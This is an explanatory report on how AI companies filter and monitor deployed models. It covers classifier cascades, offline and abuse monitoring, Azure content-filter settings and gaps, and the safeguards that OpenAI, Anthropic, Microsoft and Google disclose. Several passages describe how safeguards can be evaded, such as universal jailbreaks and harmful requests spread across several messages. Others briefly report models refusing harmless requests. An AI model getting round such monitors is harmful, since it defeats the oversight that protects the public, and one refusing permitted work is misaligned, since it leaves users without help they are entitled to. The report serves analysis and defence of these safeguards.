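# How AI companies filter and monitor their deployed models, and what they disclose about it

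## The safeguards around a deployed model

A company that offers a large language model to the public usually runs other programs around it, many of them smaller language models. These programs check requests and answers for signs of misuse, stop some of them, and keep records that the company's staff may later read. They work at inference time, when the trained model is answering requests. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run systems of this kind. All four have published information about them, though in very different amounts, in customer documentation, research papers, or the system cards and model cards that accompany a new model and report its tests, risks and safeguards.

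A classifier is a model that assigns a text or image to a category, such as harmful or harmless. A content filter is one or more classifiers that can block a prompt or an answer while the system is still handling the request. "Monitor" is a broader term for any automated system that checks prompts, answers or a model's internal states for misuse, whether or not it blocks anything.

### One request, from prompt to answer

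If a user asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus, a classifier may check the prompt before the model answers. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI assistant released in July 2025 that browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks, has a two-part check. According to its system card, a fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines which category of biological threat, if any, the text belongs to, and so whether the user may see it. This arrangement is called a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a classifier that needs more. OpenAI runs the check on the user's messages, the assistant's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

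If the prompt gets through, the model itself may decline, because companies train their models to refuse certain requests. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which word or stage a request so that the model answers when it would normally refuse. In OpenAI's test of refusal alone, the model behind ChatGPT agent gave a safe response to 87.9% of difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, leaving about one in eight for the surrounding software to catch. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's more recent *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

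A classifier can check a model's answer as it is being written and cut it off. A user of Anthropic's Claude described this in a comment on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog. The user had asked how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and the answer stopped mid-sentence, shortly after mentioning "biological monitoring". The user guessed that some genetically engineered characters in the story had triggered a bioengineering filter. Companies can also monitor the model's internal numerical states as it works, using small classifiers called activation probes.

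A system can handle a flagged request by refusing it, cutting off the response, or falling back to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ITPro reported that potentially high-risk requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

A company can review conversations after they end. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "offline" monitors that search stored conversations for harmful exchanges and for jailbreaks that got past the real-time classifiers. The monitors can search only what the company has kept, and Anthropic noted that retention and privacy rules limit how far back they can look.

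Companies can act against an account based on what their monitors find. OpenAI bans users who try to get help with biological weapons from ChatGPT agent, looks for banned users who return under new accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. With Astra, it added a milder measure, in which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Companies can also loosen safeguards for certain accounts. Anthropic exempts some vetted organizations from certain classifier actions, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two as one model with different levels of safeguards, with Fable intended for general use.

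The last safeguard is human review. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, says in its technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that human reviewers may be harder to fool than software in the near term and better at judging ambiguous cases. But they are slow, and human review means a stranger reads what a user wrote.

### Blocking now or noticing later

Some of these safeguards block and others only monitor. A classifier that blocks has to run on every request while the user waits, so it must be fast and use little compute. Offline monitors do not have these constraints, so Anthropic expects its offline classifiers to perform better, and accepts that they cannot intervene right away.

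A company may flag a harmful answer a day after the user receives it. Whether that delay matters depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic assumed in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. OpenAI made a similar assumption about biological weapons. If they are right, noticing a day late makes little difference. Anthropic conceded that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough, and it was unsure how likely that case is.

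Abuse monitoring, the review of a customer's or user's activity over time, can also catch misuse that no check on a single message can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, gives the example of a user who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which of its wires to touch together. Neither question looks suspicious alone. Abuse monitoring can connect them if the company has kept both and the user asked them from the same account.

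### Why most flags can be wrong

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare misuse is, so a company can't work it out from these two rates alone.

As an illustration, suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct.

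The share of flags that are right, called the precision, is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of conversations that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When p is tiny, the precision depends mostly on f. A perfect detection rate would raise the precision in the example only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false flag per 11,000 harmless conversations.

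If every conversation this classifier flagged were blocked, 111 harmless conversations would be interrupted for every harmful one stopped. Companies accept some of these interruptions. OpenAI wrote that it tuned the ChatGPT agent monitors to catch as much as possible, even though this meant blocking some safe uses. It also warned Astra's users that the system might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Anthropic kept its blocking classifiers narrow, and at launch they covered only biological weapons.

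A second check helps a great deal if another classifier with the same two rates reviews only what the first one flagged and its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged once | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged twice | 81 | 100 | 45% |

A cascade saves money because the second classifier processes only about 1% of the traffic. It can cost a hundred times as much per conversation as a classifier that processes all the traffic, for the same total. In practice the gain will be smaller, because both classifiers may well make the same mistakes, such as flagging a virology student's homework. The second stage also can't catch the ten harmful conversations that the first stage missed. The first stage therefore needs a high detection rate, even if most of its flags are wrong.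 OpenAI set its topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content.

Human review becomes practical only after this filtering. At five minutes each, reading 10,089 flagged conversations would take about 840 hours, and reading the 181 in the table's last row would take about 15 hours.

Even a weak detector can help identify misusers if a company counts flags across many messages. If a detector flags 20% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, someone who sends 30 harmful messages gets six flags on average, while someone who sends 30 harmless ones gets 0.3. A rule that acts on the third flag would catch about 96% of such misusers and about 0.3% of ordinary users. That is still about 3,000 of every million ordinary users, so the third flag should probably lead to a closer look rather than an immediate ban. These figures also hold only if each message's chance of being flagged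 is independent of the others. A universal jailbreak, which works reliably across a whole field of questions, breaks that assumption because it can hide all 30 messages at once. This partly explains why both Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to find and report universal jailbreaks.

The same arithmetic limits what published test results can show. OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through its enforcement process, which sent every active tester to human review, and all of them then lost their accounts. Because everyone in that traffic was playing an attacker, the exercise tested detection but could not show how many ordinary users the process would flag by mistake.

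### How safeguards came to carry the case for safety

Until the spring of 2025, the companies argued that their models were safe to release because they lacked dangerous capabilities. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, an unreliable filter is little more than an embarrassment. The AI Lab Watch post describes the alternative, which is to show that a system is safe even if it has dangerous capabilities, and reports that the companies switched to this argument between May and August 2025.

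Anthropic was first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. Its safety framework (a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards) requires stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic applied these protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. It said it could no longer rule out that the model had this capability, though it had not established this. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and in August it did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model. According to the AI Lab Watch post, Google DeepMind made a comparable statement about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, and xAI made one that month about Grok 4, which it had released in July.

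The companies hedged their wording everywhere, and their earlier assurances may have deserved hedging too, because the post argues that they had never really shown the previous generation of models to be harmless. Still, the public's safety from a model now depended on whether the filters and monitors worked, and on whether the company could keep thieves from copying the model and running it without those safeguards.

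The evidence on how well such defenses hold was mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *Second Key Update* that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time, although the rate had been falling. That figure is for prompt injection, where an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to defeat its safeguards, and it covers models in general, not the new biological classifiers specifically. *Second Key Update* described the industry's answer as defense in depth, which means using layers of safeguards that can make up for one another's failures.

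Safeguards later extended beyond biology to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI had placed Astra at "Critical", the level above, and had delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the protections.

### Three levels of disclosure

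When a company's argument that its model is safe depends on safeguards, outsiders can judge that argument only as far as the company describes the safeguards. A company can disclose that a safeguard exists, how it works, or how well it works.

xAI's statement about Grok 4 stayed at existence. The company said that it had "deployed filters" against biological and chemical weapons abuse, and the AI Lab Watch post complains that it explained neither what the filters were nor how good they were. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent goes on to mechanism: the two stages, what each one looks for, which texts they scan, and the fact that they cover all of the product's traffic. Coverage is easy to overlook. The post judged some companies' safeguards adequate if switched on, but could not tell whether they were on all the time.

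Performance is the hardest thing to disclose well, because a number means little without the test conditions. OpenAI reported that its reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a test and that 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. The test used deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, so the 65% figure does not carry over to live traffic, where dangerous content is far rarer. Anthropic published detailed results from people who attacked its classifiers, but cautioned that they had attacked earlier versions and that the deployed ones were smaller and might be less robust.

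Both companies edited their documents down from fuller internal reports, removing details that could help an attacker, among other things. Some outsiders see more than these documents contain. OpenAI, for example, gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the text of its policies and its monitors' written reasoning. Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all.

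## Microsoft: content filters and abuse monitoring on Azure

Businesses use Microsoft Foundry, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud computing service, to build products on AI models from OpenAI and other developers, such as an assistant for a hospital's nurses. Microsoft hosts the models it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's, and says that the developers of these models cannot see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Catching misuse is therefore up to Microsoft and its customers.

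Microsoft runs a content filter and an abuse monitoring system. It documents both in some detail, since customers' software has to handle cases where the filter blocks something. In newer documentation, Microsoft calls the content filter "guardrails".

### What the filter looks for

Microsoft's filter is a group of classifiers that check both the prompt and the answer. The main ones cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, the default setting blocks prompts and answers rated medium or high.

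Microsoft publishes a definition and a sample text for every level. In the violence category, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is safe, requests for instructions on hurting someone are medium, and planning an attack on a group of people is high. Some boundaries are odd. The safe level covers violent terms in history and education, but the medium level includes historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse or glorify it. Under that definition, the default filter could block some of a history teacher's chatbot content.

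Other classifiers give a yes-or-no answer. By default, Microsoft checks prompts for jailbreak attempts and checks answers for protected code and protected text, such as song lyrics. For models that accept images, it also checks for prompts that try to identify a person or infer sensitive attributes. Image generators have further checks, including ones for deceptive pictures of political candidates, depictions of public figures, and protected artworks and studio characters.

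Microsoft now lists twelve risks that a customer can choose to check for. The newer ones include personal information, answers that the source documents do not support, and indirect attacks, which are instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads. For agents, which carry out tasks using outside tools, the filter can also check what the agent sends to a tool and what comes back. Both checks are still in preview.

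An agent's filter settings completely replace those of the underlying model, so customers can easily leave gaps by mistake. In Microsoft's example, a customer sets the agent to check for violence in the user's messages and the final answer, but not in tool calls or their results. Violent content that passes between the agent and its tools then goes unfiltered, even if the model's own settings would catch it.

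Microsoft trained and tested the four main text classifiers in eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese), and warns that quality may vary in others. In a chat, it checks only the user's latest message and the model's answer for the four harms. Someone who spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages may therefore get past the check on prompts, leaving the check on the answer to catch it.

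### What the customer's software receives

If the filter blocks a prompt, the model doesn't answer, and the customer's software receives an error with the standard web code 400, "Bad Request", and the label "content_filter". If the filter stops an answer instead, the response arrives with "content_filter" as the reason it ended. Microsoft says the software can identify which category was responsible in both cases. The user may see anything from a helpful explanation to a crash, depending on how the customer wrote the software.

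The filter can also return annotations that show the severity rating in each category and whether the filter blocked the text. These cover text that passes too, so customers can see, for example, that the filter rated a prompt low for violence and let it through. They can also get ratings in categories where they have switched blocking off.

Each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. When an answer appears on screen as the model writes it, the filter normally holds back each chunk of text until it has checked it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a faster alternative, open to all customers, in which the text appears immediately and the filter checks it afterward. Microsoft guarantees that any warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage.

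A thousand characters is roughly 150 to 200 words, so a user could read a whole paragraph of harmful text before the warning arrives. Microsoft advises customers who choose this mode to write software that removes the text afterwards. Removal may be enough for song lyrics or an insult, but it does little good once someone has read or copied dangerous instructions. Microsoft suggests the fast mode for uses like internal programming tools and creative writing, and the slower one for public chatbots in regulated industries.

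### Who can loosen the filter

Every customer can set the threshold for each of the four harms to low, medium or high. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off, fully or in part, and only those that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program can apply.

Microsoft's documentation reverses the meaning of the filter thresholds in two places. A threshold of Low is the strictest because it blocks everything rated low or above, while High blocks only the most severe content. But the table in Microsoft's overview labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", next to descriptions that show the opposite. The setup guide makes the same mistake when it advises customers to start with strict settings by choosing "higher severity thresholds". A customer who followed this advice would start with the weakest setting other than off.

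### A hospital's question about self-harm

Microsoft's sample text for low severity is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A nurse might ask a hospital's assistant, "A patient has had thoughts of self-harm since her brother died. What should I ask her?" The classifier might give this question the same rating, or it might rate it safe because of the medical setting.

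If the filter rates the question as low severity, the question passes at the default threshold, and the hospital's software receives an annotation that gives the severity as low and "filtered" as false. The result is the same at a threshold of High. At a threshold of Low, the filter blocks the question, and the nurse gets an error message instead of advice.

The nurse then asks how patients on psychiatric wards most often hurt themselves, so that the staff can remove the means. Microsoft's definition of medium severity includes text that seeks advice or instructions on how to self-harm, and a classifier could easily mistake the nurse's question for such a request. The default filter would then block it.

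| Severity rating of the question | Threshold at Low | Threshold at Medium (default) | Threshold at High | Blocking off (needs approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Low | Blocked | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Medium | Blocked | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| High | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |

With annotations on, the software receives the rating in every one of these cases.

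The hospital could raise the threshold to High, but the filter would then also pass medium-rated messages from patients, which can include bullying that encourages self-harm. Microsoft lets customers choose a filter setting for each request, so a better solution would be to use High for nurses who have logged in and keep Medium for everyone else. The hospital would also need to loosen the check on answers, because a useful answer to the nurse's second question would describe methods of self-harm and might itself be rated medium.

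The hospital would have less freedom if it used Microsoft's ready-made healthcare agent service. Customers who connect an Azure OpenAI model to that service must turn on the filters for self-harm, hate, sexual content, violence and jailbreaks, because the service uses these filters for its own abuse monitoring.

### How often the filter is wrong

Microsoft's guides to the filter give no detection rate or false positive rate for any category. The sample texts show what each classifier is supposed to do, but not how often it succeeds.

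Users have reported mistaken blocks on Microsoft's question forum. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, described a telephone assistant that answers questions about vaccination from public health sources. "Are vaccines safe?" went through, but "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" produced a 400 error, so the assistant could not correct the belief the caller had asked about. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff called such blocks false positives and suggested rewording the prompts, which is hard to do on a helpline because the prompts come from the public.

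The error that Rota posted gave no category, so it is unclear which classifier was responsible. A volunteer moderator guessed that the filter treats some claims about vaccines as dangerous medical misinformation, but Microsoft's list of risks does not include medical misinformation. The staff moderator also told Rota that no one can fully turn the filter off, although Microsoft's documentation says approved customers can.

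Some complaints about Azure's content filters are probably about refusals by the model itself. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported that requests about booking medical appointments failed even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest ordinary setting. The software received a polite refusal, whereas a blocked prompt would have produced an error. This suggests that the model declined the requests, and changing the filter thresholds does not change how the model behaves.

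Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing, and they can measure some of this. If the hospital ran 2,000 ordinary questions through the filter and it blocked 20, the false positive rate on the hospital's traffic would be about 1%. The detection rate is harder to measure, because the hospital would need a large collection of realistic harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. Microsoft is in a much better position to run that test and publish the result.

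### From flagged text to a suspended customer

Abuse monitoring starts with classifiers that flag harmful text and images in prompts and answers and rate their severity. Microsoft then scores the customer's pattern of use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behavior looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, are likely to produce a high score.

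Microsoft may then sample the suspicious prompts and answers for review. By default, an AI model reviews them, often a large language model. If the model's confidence is too low in a complex case, or automated review is unavailable, an authorized Microsoft employee may read the text and confirm or correct the classification. This process resembles OpenAI's cascades, with people as the last and most expensive stage.

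If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain the problem, or to fix it and prevent it from happening again. If the customer does neither, Microsoft may suspend or end their access. It may also do so without giving the customer that chance if the abuse is severe or recurring.

In an older description of the process, Microsoft went straight from detecting a pattern to possible review by employees. Microsoft added AI review in November 2024, according to the change log on its privacy page.

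Microsoft does not publish the scores that trigger a review or an email. It also gives no figures in these pages for how much text it samples, how many customers reach human review, or how many lose access. Publishing the trigger scores could help abusers stay just below them, but a yearly count of suspended customers probably wouldn't help them avoid detection.

An assistant in the hospital's psychiatric ward would regularly produce text about self-harm, some of it rated medium or high severity. An AI reviewer would presumably classify this text as legitimate, but Microsoft does not explain how it accounts for a customer's line of work, or whether looser filter settings change the score a customer gets for the same text.

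It is also hard for abuse monitoring to pick out one bad user among many good ones. Microsoft says it analyzes abuse by Azure resource, which is a customer's own installation of the service. For a business with thousands of users, this mixes all their traffic together.

With the weak detector described earlier, a user who sends 30 harmful messages triggers about six flags. If that user is one of a customer's 10,000, and the others send 30 harmless messages each, the others trigger about 3,000 flags. The total would vary by about 50 from month to month by chance, so six extra flags would not be noticeable. Microsoft might still notice that user if the messages were severe enough, because it considers severity as well as frequency.

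A separate Azure feature scores individual users and ranks them in a report. It works only if the customer sends Microsoft a user identifier with each request. Otherwise, the customer has to work out which user is responsible for misuse.

### What Microsoft stores and who can read it

Microsoft's rules on storage have become less specific. In the 2024 version of *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft stated that it stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. By May 2026, it had removed that sentence from the page. Microsoft now says that its automated review does not store prompts and answers, and that it keeps a separate store for human review. It gives no time limit for that store and does not make clear whether the store holds all prompts and answers or only those the system has flagged.

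| | 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for abuse monitoring | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | A store for human review, with no stated period |
| Usual first reviewer | An employee | An AI model |
| What employees can open | Flagged text | Flagged text, or text in a suspicious pattern of use |
| Customers with an exemption | No storage or human review | No storage or human review, but automated review may continue |

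The 30-day limit may still apply. In *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*, Lesson (2026) asked how to keep data from property appraisals out of Microsoft's records. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff replied that Azure OpenAI keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default. Either Microsoft still follows this rule but no longer states it on its privacy page, or the moderator was repeating an old rule. Companies that must tell their own users how long their data is kept need a more definite answer.

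Under Microsoft's stated rules, employees can look up individual requests by number but can't browse freely. They must use specially secured computers, and a team manager has to approve access each time. Microsoft keeps the stored text in the geographic area where the customer set up its service. If the customer deploys a model in the European Economic Area, the employees who review its data are there too. However, under a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process a European customer's prompts in any region that hosts the model, even though the stored copies stay in Europe.

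Customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends both the storage and the human review. A hospital, for example, may be unwilling or legally unable to let strangers read what its patients write. As with switching off the filter, only customers with an account team or in an eligible program can get it. They can check that it is working by looking for a setting named "ContentLogging" with the value "false", which appears only when storage is off.

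The exemption doesn't end all monitoring. Microsoft may still run automated checks on prompts and answers as they pass through, and can limit or suspend a customer's access if it finds severe or recurring abuse. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to avoid further limits. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review, so an exempt hospital is more exposed to an automated mistake, and Microsoft has no stored record to help correct it. Anthropic has its own arrangement for customers with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and answers.

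The exemption covers only data stored for abuse monitoring. Some optional features, such as those that save earlier messages in a conversation, keep data in the customer's own part of Azure until the customer deletes it. A hospital that wants nothing stored also has to avoid those features.

### Severe misuse and Microsoft's safety framework

Microsoft addresses the most dangerous uses of AI in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The first version (2025) set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy, meaning models' ability to act on their own. The 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation. The framework is one of the twelve company policies that the research nonprofit METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

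The framework covers what a model can do, while the Azure filter checks what a particular text contains. The framework provides for Microsoft to watch for early signs of a high-risk capability, assess the model more deeply, apply security and safety measures, and then decide whether to deploy it. Customers choose the filter's settings within Microsoft's limits.

Microsoft's guardrails cover twelve risks, but biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are not among them. The violence category would catch some requests for help with a weapon, because it covers instructions for harming people and plans to use explosives. But a request for help growing a dangerous virus can read like a laboratory protocol, with no mention of hurting anyone, and nothing in Microsoft's definitions of violent content clearly applies to such a text. OpenAI and Anthropic built dedicated biological classifiers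 for this kind of request.

Microsoft may have safeguards that it does not list. Its abuse monitoring looks for the harms in its content rules for customers, which could be broader than the filter's categories. Microsoft may also treat its most capable models differently. Between July 2025 and April 2026, it added a warning to its abuse monitoring page that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. The warning does not name the models or give the criteria.

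Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 450 internal reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. These reviews took place before release, so the figures don't show how much misuse the company found among customers afterwards.

The gap matters most for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI justifies releasing some of them partly by citing its own monitors. Microsoft says that the models it hosts on Azure do not interact with ChatGPT or any other service OpenAI operates. OpenAI's biology monitors and account bans therefore would not cover someone who used the same model through Azure, unless Microsoft ran equivalents of its own, and Microsoft's public list of guardrails does not include any.

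## Google: what its safety documents say about monitoring Gemini

Google trains and hosts its Gemini models, judges how dangerous they are, and runs the filters around them, so it has no gap like the one between OpenAI's monitors and Microsoft's. Its research lab, Google DeepMind, publishes model cards and longer safety reports that describe some of this work.

These documents follow Google's safety framework, which sets critical capability levels. A model that reaches one may pose a severe risk unless Google adds safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds to detect when a model may be getting close to a level.

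### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that explores several hypotheses in parallel, without having settled whether it had reached the first critical capability level for CBRN weapons. At the time, a model reached that level if it could significantly help someone with few resources, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

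Eight Google experts and seven outside experts worked through attack scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. They estimated that it gave substantial help with some steps, compared with searching the web. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold, that more study was needed to determine whether it had reached the level itself, and that Google had added safeguards as a precaution.

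Google described these safeguards in little more than a page. It wrote that "model-level and system-level interventions" stop the model from giving material help with CBRN attacks. "Model-level" presumably refers to training and "system-level" to the surrounding software, but Google did not say whether that software includes classifiers, or whether it checks prompts, answers or both.

Google was more specific about what happens afterwards. An automated offline process reviews usage and flags possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, then read the flagged prompts and responses. Google uses the results to check whether its safeguards work and to improve the ones that act in real time. It may disable an account, but only if a human reviewer has confirmed egregious misuse.

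Google argued that building such a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives its safeguards many chances to detect the attempt. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on much the same assumption. Google left out the numbers needed to work out how much this helps. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each harmful exchange, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60. If the chance per exchange is 1%, the chance of catching at least one falls to 45%.

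The model also has rate limits, which cap how much a user can ask in a given period. They slow down anyone who tries one jailbreak after another, and they spread a long project over more days, which gives human reviewers more time to find it.

Google measured the model's dangerous capabilities with the new safeguards switched off. It did not publish the same test with them on, which would have shown how much they helped. Its red teams, which simulate attacks, tested the safeguards against universal jailbreaks, but the card does not include the results. Google also wrote a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards deal with the risks. An internal council reviewed it before launch, but Google did not publish it.

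The card includes figures for ordinary content safety. For example, Deep Think scored 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while staying safe, and Google acknowledged that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests. But Google presented these as results for the model, and they don't include an error rate for any filter or monitor around it.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism

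Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, criticized Google that month in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He wrote that Google DeepMind used classifiers, but that its report had "almost no information about its safeguards". He complained that it did not even specify that the classifiers block bad outputs, or how robust they were. He thought OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that they worked.

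He was right about blocking and robustness. The card comes closest to mentioning a blocking classifier with the phrase "safety filtering", which appears in a list of general measures outside the CBRN section. His "almost no information" is a little harsh, though, because Google did describe its offline monitoring, human review and rule for disabling accounts.

Stein-Perlman also examined how Google protects the model from theft. Google said its security matched the second of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. He found the claim entirely credible but thought this level of security was too weak for a model that might help with biological weapons.

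He also doubted Google's plan for AI systems that pursue their own goals, partly because the company had given so little detail about its misuse safeguards. He called the plan good in the abstract, but not credible without more detail or transparency.

### Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the new model had reached no critical capability level. Google judged the model acceptable to deploy on that basis, so its case for release no longer depended on safeguards. The report also says that further analysis found Deep Think had not reached the CBRN level either, but it does not include that analysis.

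Google had revised its framework in September to base the CBRN level on whether a model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the new alert threshold, even though it beat Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and did about as well on a virology test. The new definition probably explains part of the improvement in Gemini 3 Pro's safety rating. It may well be better than the old one, since Google's testers found that the model mostly saved time by summarizing public information and left out details that an attacker would need.

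Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Google said it would keep deploying safeguards for both CBRN and cybersecurity as a precaution, and that the cybersecurity safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed".

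The 25-page report contains no measurement to support that assessment and covers the safeguards in about a page. Google wrote that the safeguards "may include" filters that guide the model's responses to certain queries, training that aligns its answers with safety guidelines, and the filtering and processing of inputs. The word "may" leaves it unclear which of these Google was using.

Google was clearer about which responses it allows. It considers concrete help with an attack a violation, but accepts responses that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. In cybersecurity, the model may analyze a publicly known exploit, or discuss attack techniques in general if the information is easy to find online. A student could therefore ask how a famous piece of malware worked, but a request for help adapting it to break into a named company's servers would presumably be refused.

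The report also lists defenses against prompt injection, which here means instructions hidden in material the model reads. They include using classifiers to detect such instructions, removing suspicious links, and asking the user for confirmation. This time Google did mention classifiers, but they look for hidden instructions rather than for users who want help with a weapon.

Google again wrote that internal and external red teams continually test the safeguards, and again gave no results. The November report omits three measures that Google had described in August: two-tier monitoring, human review of flagged conversations and the disabling of accounts. The report doesn't show whether Google still used them.

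The report is much more exact about the model's written reasoning. Google found that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's answer. Reasoning must be readable and honest for a monitor to find harmful plans in it. The figures show that the reasoning was suitable for monitoring, but not that Google had a monitor reading it.

### The framework and what it leaves to each report

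Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) gives examples of safeguards that Google may use for models that reach a misuse level: safety training, monitoring and analysis, account moderation, finding and patching jailbreaks, verifying users, and paying outsiders to report flaws. Google says it can't always anticipate what future models will need, so it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level.

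Under the framework, Google develops safeguards for a dangerous capability, tests how robust they are, and assesses the remaining risk. Google must also write a safety case if the model has reached a critical level. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may update the assessment after release if it learns of incidents. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. These levels require the risk assessment but not the safety case.

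When Google assesses the remaining risk, it can consider other companies' models. Google reasons that if a rival's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google could therefore consider weaker filters sufficient when its competitors' filters are weak.

The framework also says that if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. This may include its test results and its plans for safeguards. But if Google judges that its safeguards are sufficient, it can consider the risk mitigated, and the provision then doesn't call for it to share information that officials could use to check that judgment.

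The framework leaves the choice of safeguards open, so the details have to come from the report on each model. Google DeepMind says on its safety web page that its safety reports contain its "mitigation plans" and the full results of its evaluations. In July 2026, the only report listed there was the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which has one page on safeguards.

### Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026

Google published much more about safeguards with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. At the start of October 2026, it gave the model to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these users got the model without its guardrails. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses and the public on October 13.

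Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on inference-time safeguards, on monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and on trusted access, including the Fairwind Program. The section on inference-time safeguards is only about a page long, and the one on monitoring and account enforcement is shorter.

The larger change is in how Google describes its testing. The report devotes eight pages to misuse safeguards, whereas in August 2025 Google covered the testing of Deep Think's safeguards in one paragraph. The eight pages include sections on the safeguards' coverage and their robustness against attackers. Both sections treat cybersecurity separately from CBRN or chemical and biological harm, and the robustness section explains how Google evaluates the severity of a jailbreak.

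Google also explained the safeguards in a blog post by Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an article on an Italian technology news site, summarizes the post and describes three layers that work against jailbreaks in real time:

1. The first layer analyzes the request together with the context of the conversation.
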